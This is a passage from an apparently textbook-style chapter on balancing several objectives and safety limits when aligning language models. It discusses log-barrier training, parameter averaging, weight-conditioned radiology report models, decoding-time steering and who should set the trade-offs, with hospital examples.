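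Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy in the training run stays within the limits. These limits again apply to averages, so a single response can still exceed them. The proof assumes a starting policy known to meet the limits, known bounds on how fast the policy's behaviour can change, and that a policy at any limit can be adjusted to move back inside it.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct compared the method with a primal-dual one, training only eight parameters and using Safe RLHF's scorers to simulate the evaluators. Judged by their estimated margins, 43.5% of the primal-dual policies broke the limit, while none of the log-barrier policies did. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the log-barrier method and to 2.94 with the primal-dual method.

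With one safety limit, the experiment's settings require about 157 million simulated judgements over 300 steps, more than any hospital could collect from pharmacists. Halving the permitted error multiplies the leading term of the theoretical bound on feedback by 256.

For most text generation, the hospital doesn't need a guarantee of safety during training. If software scores the drafts and no patient sees them, a dangerous leaflet harms nobody, and the hospital can concentrate on the version it releases. Safe exploration matters when training uses live conversations, when patients or callers may act on experimental answers, or when developers deploy intermediate versions. For example, if an emergency call centre's system learns during real calls, even its first bad instruction reaches someone who needs help. Safe exploration also matters for agents that act through software, since a wrong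 action can corrupt a database, as Arora and colleagues note.

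## Choosing the trade-off after training

Training gives a policy one balance between the objectives, but its users may want different ones. A screening clinic wants chest X-ray reports that mention every possible abnormality, while a specialist confirming a diagnosis wants few false alarms. The right balance is also hard to state before seeing what the policy can do. A hospital that values completeness twice as much as brevity can't tell in advance whether that weighting will produce a one-page leaflet or a four-page one.

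The simplest approach is to train a policy for every set of weights and compare the results. With weights in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 training runs for two objectives and 286 for four. It takes less computation to train one model per objective and average their parameters, to train one model that takes the weights as an input, or to steer a frozen model as it generates text.

### Comparing sets of policies

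Each of these methods gives a set of policies, and researchers usually compare these sets by their *hypervolume*. This is the size of the region of outcomes that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, measured from a reference point that is worse than all the policies.

If leaflet-writing policy A averages 0.9 on fluency and 0.7 on procedure, and policy B averages 0.7 and 0.9, each covers a rectangle of area 0.63 when the reference point is (0, 0). The rectangles overlap in a square of area 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the hypervolume is 0.63 + 0.63 − 0.49 = 0.77.

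Suppose another developer offers a single policy that averages 0.85 on both objectives. Its hypervolume is only 0.72, but a hospital that values the two equally gets a total of 1.70 from it, compared with 1.60 from A or B. A set with a large hypervolume covers many preferences, which is little use to a hospital that has only one.

The ranking also depends on the reference point. If that point moves to (0.6, 0.6), A and B together have a hypervolume of 0.05 and the single policy has 0.0625, so the ranking reverses.

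### Averaging the parameters of separate models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced the averaging method for reinforcement learning with different rewards:

1. Make one copy of the same starting model for each objective.
2. Train each copy on its own reward alone.
3. Average the parameters of the copies, $\theta = a_1\theta_1 + \dots + a_k\theta_k$, with coefficients that are at least 0 and add up to 1.
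4. Try several sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keep the one that best suits the user.

Only step 2 involves training, so four objectives take four runs. The averaged model is no larger or slower than the original.

Averaging the parameters of two networks can easily produce a useless network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. The settings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both multiply the input by 4, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs zero. Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model are less likely to be this far apart, because fine-tuning changes them relatively little. Rame and colleagues note that the method does not work for networks trained from scratch.

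When the copies stay close, averaging their parameters can do better than choosing between them at random. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, with fluency $1-\theta^2$ and accuracy $1-(1-\theta)^2$. The fluency copy has $\theta = 0$ and (fluency, accuracy) scores of (1, 0), and the accuracy copy has $\theta = 1$ and scores of (0, 1). Choosing either copy with equal probability gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), while the averaged model has $\theta = 0.5$ and scores (0.75, 0.75).

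The working hypothesis of Rame and colleagues is that averaging is at least as good as such a coin toss on every reward. They prove that this approximately holds for simple curved rewards like these, and their experiments support it. In one, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise news, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. They compared the averaged models with models trained separately for different reward weights by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where lower is better. Averaging needed only two training runs and came close to the results of many. It scored 0.367 on news, against 0.340 for separate training, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186.

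With two copies, the method can only reach outcomes along one curve between them. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Soups* that it also applies the same coefficients to every prompt and every layer of the network. A question about mixing painkillers may need a different balance from one about visiting hours.

The best coefficients can differ from the user's weights. Rame and colleagues found that using the weights directly as coefficients was close to optimal for image captions, but Kong and colleagues found that doing so lost up to 24.7% of the attainable value in a summarising task. Trying several coefficients on validation prompts, as in step 4, reduces this loss without more training.

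Kong and colleagues add a small network that chooses the coefficients at each layer based on the text so far. They create many versions of this network by random variation, keep those that add most to the hypervolume, and let the user choose from the final set. In their tests on three tasks, their method achieved the best hypervolume among the methods that users can adjust. The search takes a long time because every candidate network has to generate text before it can be scored.

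### One model that takes the weights as input

A *weight-conditioned* model receives the reward weights along with the prompt. For each training example, the developer draws new weights at random, gives them to the model and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the rewards. The model can then learn to write differently for different weights. This requires only one training run and one stored model, but the model has to learn a whole range of behaviour in that run. Because training always uses a weighted sum, the method targets only the part of the Pareto front that weighted sums can select.

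Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, applied this to chest X-ray reports with a small model, not a large language model. One reward was BLEU-1, which measures the overlap in single words between the generated report and the radiologist's. The other was an F1 score, which combines precision and recall for 14 findings that a program extracts from both reports. Recall is the share of findings in the radiologist's report that also appear in the generated one.

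| Weight on wording | Weight on findings | BLEU-1 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.416 | 0.363 | 0.315 | 0.316 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.407 | 0.393 | 0.363 | 0.329 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.405 | 0.412 | 0.364 | 0.335 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.392 | 0.436 | 0.376 | 0.353 |

The control works, but its range is narrow. Moving all the weight from wording to findings raised F1 by 0.037. (The paper's text gives the improvement as 0.363 to 0.436, but those are the precision figures in its table.) In one example, the version with all its weight on findings reported a mildly enlarged heart and congested blood vessels in the lungs, as the radiologist had. The version with all its weight on wording left out both, so a hospital would have little reason to offer that setting.

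Xiao and colleagues compare their model with earlier systems using the wording scores from one end of this range and the clinical scores from the other, but no single setting achieved both. On a second dataset, they used two measures of shared wording as the rewards. Moving all the weight from one to the other changed the second score by only 0.002, because the two rewards measure nearly the same thing and so give the user almost no trade-off to choose.

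Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, offer a more useful choice. Their clinical reward is

$$r_{\text{clinical}} = w \cdot \text{precision} + (1-w) \cdot \text{recall}.$$

For each training image, $w$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and used both to compute the reward and to adjust the network's internal signals. The total reward is 90% clinical reward and 10% measures of shared wording. The model writes five reports per image, and their rewards are standardised within that group, as in GRPO.

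Precision rose and recall fell as $w$ increased, so a screening clinic could use a low setting and a specialist a high one. F1 was highest at $w$ = 0.3, with a precision of 0.505, a recall of 0.656 and an F1 of 0.571. (This can't be compared with the F1 figures from Xiao and colleagues, who evidently average over findings in a different way.)

For every 100 findings that are present, the model at this setting reports 66, misses 34 and adds 64 that are not there. MLRG, the competing system with the highest F1, has a precision of 0.549 and a recall of 0.468, so it misses 53 and adds 38. If a missed finding and a false alarm are equally bad, MLRG is better, with 91 errors to 98, even though its F1 is lower, at 0.505. If a missed finding is twice as bad as a false alarm, the new model is better, with a weighted total of 132 to MLRG's 144. A clinic should therefore choose $w$ based on its own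 estimate of how harmful each kind of error is, rather than use the value that maximizes F1.

Both studies scored findings with an automatic labelling program, and Chen and colleagues leave a test with human readers to future work. A model that reports nearly as many false findings as correct ones, even at its best setting, isn't ready for unsupervised use.

The control can also have no effect on a weight-conditioned model's output, or work only for some kinds of prompt, so developers need to measure results at each setting. Adding an objective later requires retraining the model, whereas parameter averaging requires training only one more copy.

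### Steering a frozen model

*Decoding* turns a model's probabilities into text, one token at a time. Steering at this stage uses scorers to influence the text without changing the model's parameters. In *best-of-N*, the model writes N complete responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. Token-level methods raise or lower the probability of each possible next token according to a score for the text so far.

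Neither requires training the policy, though the scorers still need training. Changing the trade-off only requires changing the weights in the score. But steering can only select from what the frozen model can write.

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods at seven settings of the weights on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A language model scored the responses. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the three qualities' scores, which is low if any one of them is low. ARGS is a token-level method, and MOD mixes the token probabilities of several models, each trained for a different objective.

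| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced score | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, no steering | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.495 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.471 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.396 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.163 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.506 |
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.580 |

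MOD had the highest safety score and refused 66.6% of the prompts. Rewarded soups had a larger hypervolume than the frozen model but a lower balanced score, though its results varied greatly between settings. With equal weights, its balanced score was 0.763, slightly better than the frozen model's. With all the weight on harmlessness, quality fell to 0.408 while safety reached 0.998, because that setting uses the harmlessness model alone, without averaging.

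Swiss-Knife uses a separate instruction-tuned model to write seven candidates for each step of a response, scores them with three small add-ons to the frozen model, and picks one through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. It came first on everything except safety, but the separate model may account for part of its lead over the frozen model.

Karmakar and colleagues also found no significant relation between the weights they requested and the qualities of the system's output. The honesty score was 0.649 with all the weight on honesty and 0.694 with none. A hospital that bought this system for its adjustable settings would get a better model, but changing the settings would have little effect.

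Steering also slows the model down. The frozen model wrote 24.5 tokens per second, compared with 8.1 for MOD, 4.1 for ARGS and 2.1 for Swiss-Knife. A 300-token leaflet therefore takes about 12 seconds without steering and more than two minutes with Swiss-Knife. The longer wait is acceptable for a discharge letter but not for instructions to someone calling about a fire.

### Setting λ at decoding time

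These methods leave the user to guess the weights. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), a method from July 2026, calculates one from a limit on average cost, by solving the same dual problem that can set λ before training. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect typical prompts, let the frozen model write several responses to each, and score every response for reward $r$ and cost $c$.
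2. For a trial value of λ, give each response a weight of $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ and compute the weighted average cost.
3. Raise λ if this cost is over the limit and lower it if it is under, halving the search range each time.
4. Use $r - \lambda c$ as the score when steering the model.

The search works because the weighted average cost never rises as λ increases. In the earlier three-answer example, where the reference model refuses 10% of the time, the average cost is over the limit at λ = 7 and well under it at λ = 10. The next trial value is the midpoint, 8.5, where the average cost is almost exactly at the limit.

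The experiments used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Changing the limit takes almost no time because it requires only a new search over the same scores.

The value of λ is exact for whole responses because the weights in step 2 are the ones that turn the frozen model into the optimal policy under a KL penalty. To follow that policy, one can draw many responses from the frozen model and pick one at random using those weights. As the number of responses grows, the result approaches the optimal policy, and its average cost approaches the limit. (This assumes that the calibration prompts and scores are representative.)

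Choosing tokens one at a time would require knowing the combined score of every possible continuation. Suppose there are two possible opening words and β is 1. After the first word, half the continuations have a combined score of 1 and half have −1. After the second, all have 0. A scorer that predicts the average gives both words 0, but the optimal policy gives the first word a weight of $(e^{1}+e^{-1})/2 = 1.54$ and the second a weight of 1, because later choices can favour the good continuations. A real text has too many continuations for this calculation, so token-level methods approximate it. With these methods, λ is a sensible starting value, but it doesn't guarantee that the average cost will meet the limit.

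Best-of-N isn't quite exact either, although the paper presents it as the case the theory covers. It always returns the highest-scoring answer, regardless of β, instead of choosing at random by weight. In the three-answer example at λ = 8.5, a refusal scores 0.1 and a careful answer −0.05. Best-of-20 therefore refuses whenever the sample contains a refusal, which is 88% of the time, whereas the optimal policy refuses half the time.

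The mismatch seems to be much smaller with learned scorers, whose scores vary continuously. These are the results for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not attainable |

The policy met every attainable limit, but only narrowly once the limit was strict enough to affect its output. λ rose tenfold as the limit moved from −4.25 to −4.50, which suggests that the frozen model could produce almost nothing safer.

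As in HC-RLHF, the cost model learned only from comparisons, so these limits don't correspond to any particular rate of harm. The researchers set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, based on the cost scores each model's responses already received.

In the main comparison for Llama, Safe RLHF, which changes the model's parameters, gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. The learned scorers rated best-of-20 with the calculated λ as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. All three token-level methods were less helpful than the unsteered model. But a GPT-4o-mini judge rated best-of-20 almost the same with no penalty, with the calculated λ and with a larger one. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. They may be right, but a human evaluation would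 be more convincing, because the learned scorers come from the same line of work as the ones that steered the model.

### Who should choose

Rame and colleagues argue that choosing weights before training leaves the decision to engineers and makes it less transparent. Choosing afterwards lets the people affected compare actual texts. But Rame and colleagues also worry that tailored models could reinforce people's biases, and they support "personalization within bounds", a phrase from earlier work.

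A patient can reasonably choose the leaflet's length and reading level, since the patient bears the consequences and can see the result. The clinic should set the balance between missed findings and false alarms in an X-ray report, because it knows what follow-up tests involve and how many it can carry out. There are good reasons not to let users change the limit on dangerous instructions.

Users who adjust the trade-off themselves can't judge the risk of a rare failure from their own experience. If 1% of leaflets are dangerous, a nurse who reads 50 of them has a 61% chance of seeing none, and may conclude that a looser setting is safe. The person who changes the setting is also often not the person who gets hurt. An adjustable control also needs more testing. A hospital that requires 300 clean leaflets before it releases a policy needs 3,300 for a control with 11 positions.

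The people who set fixed limits can be wrong too, and a limit that suits most wards may not suit all of them. A palliative care team, for example, may need to discuss doses that would be dangerous for other patients. If the policy refuses, the team will get its text from a source with no limits. This is a good reason to let an accountable group, such as the hospital's medication safety committee, set different limits for different wards, but a weak reason to give every user a slider. The committee should also limit refusals, since a user who turns caution up to its maximum can make the policy useless to patients.

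How firmly a limit holds depends on the method. With a weight-conditioned model, the hospital can reject any setting it hasn't tested. With parameter averaging, it could train the fluency copy and the completeness copy under the same safety limit and let users mix the two. If averaging is also at least as good on safety as choosing between the copies at random, every mixture will meet the limit. Rame and colleagues did not test this with limits, so the hospital would still have to check the mixtures. With decoding-time steering, the hospital can set a minimum for λ, but anyone with direct access to the frozen model can run it without the safety scorer.
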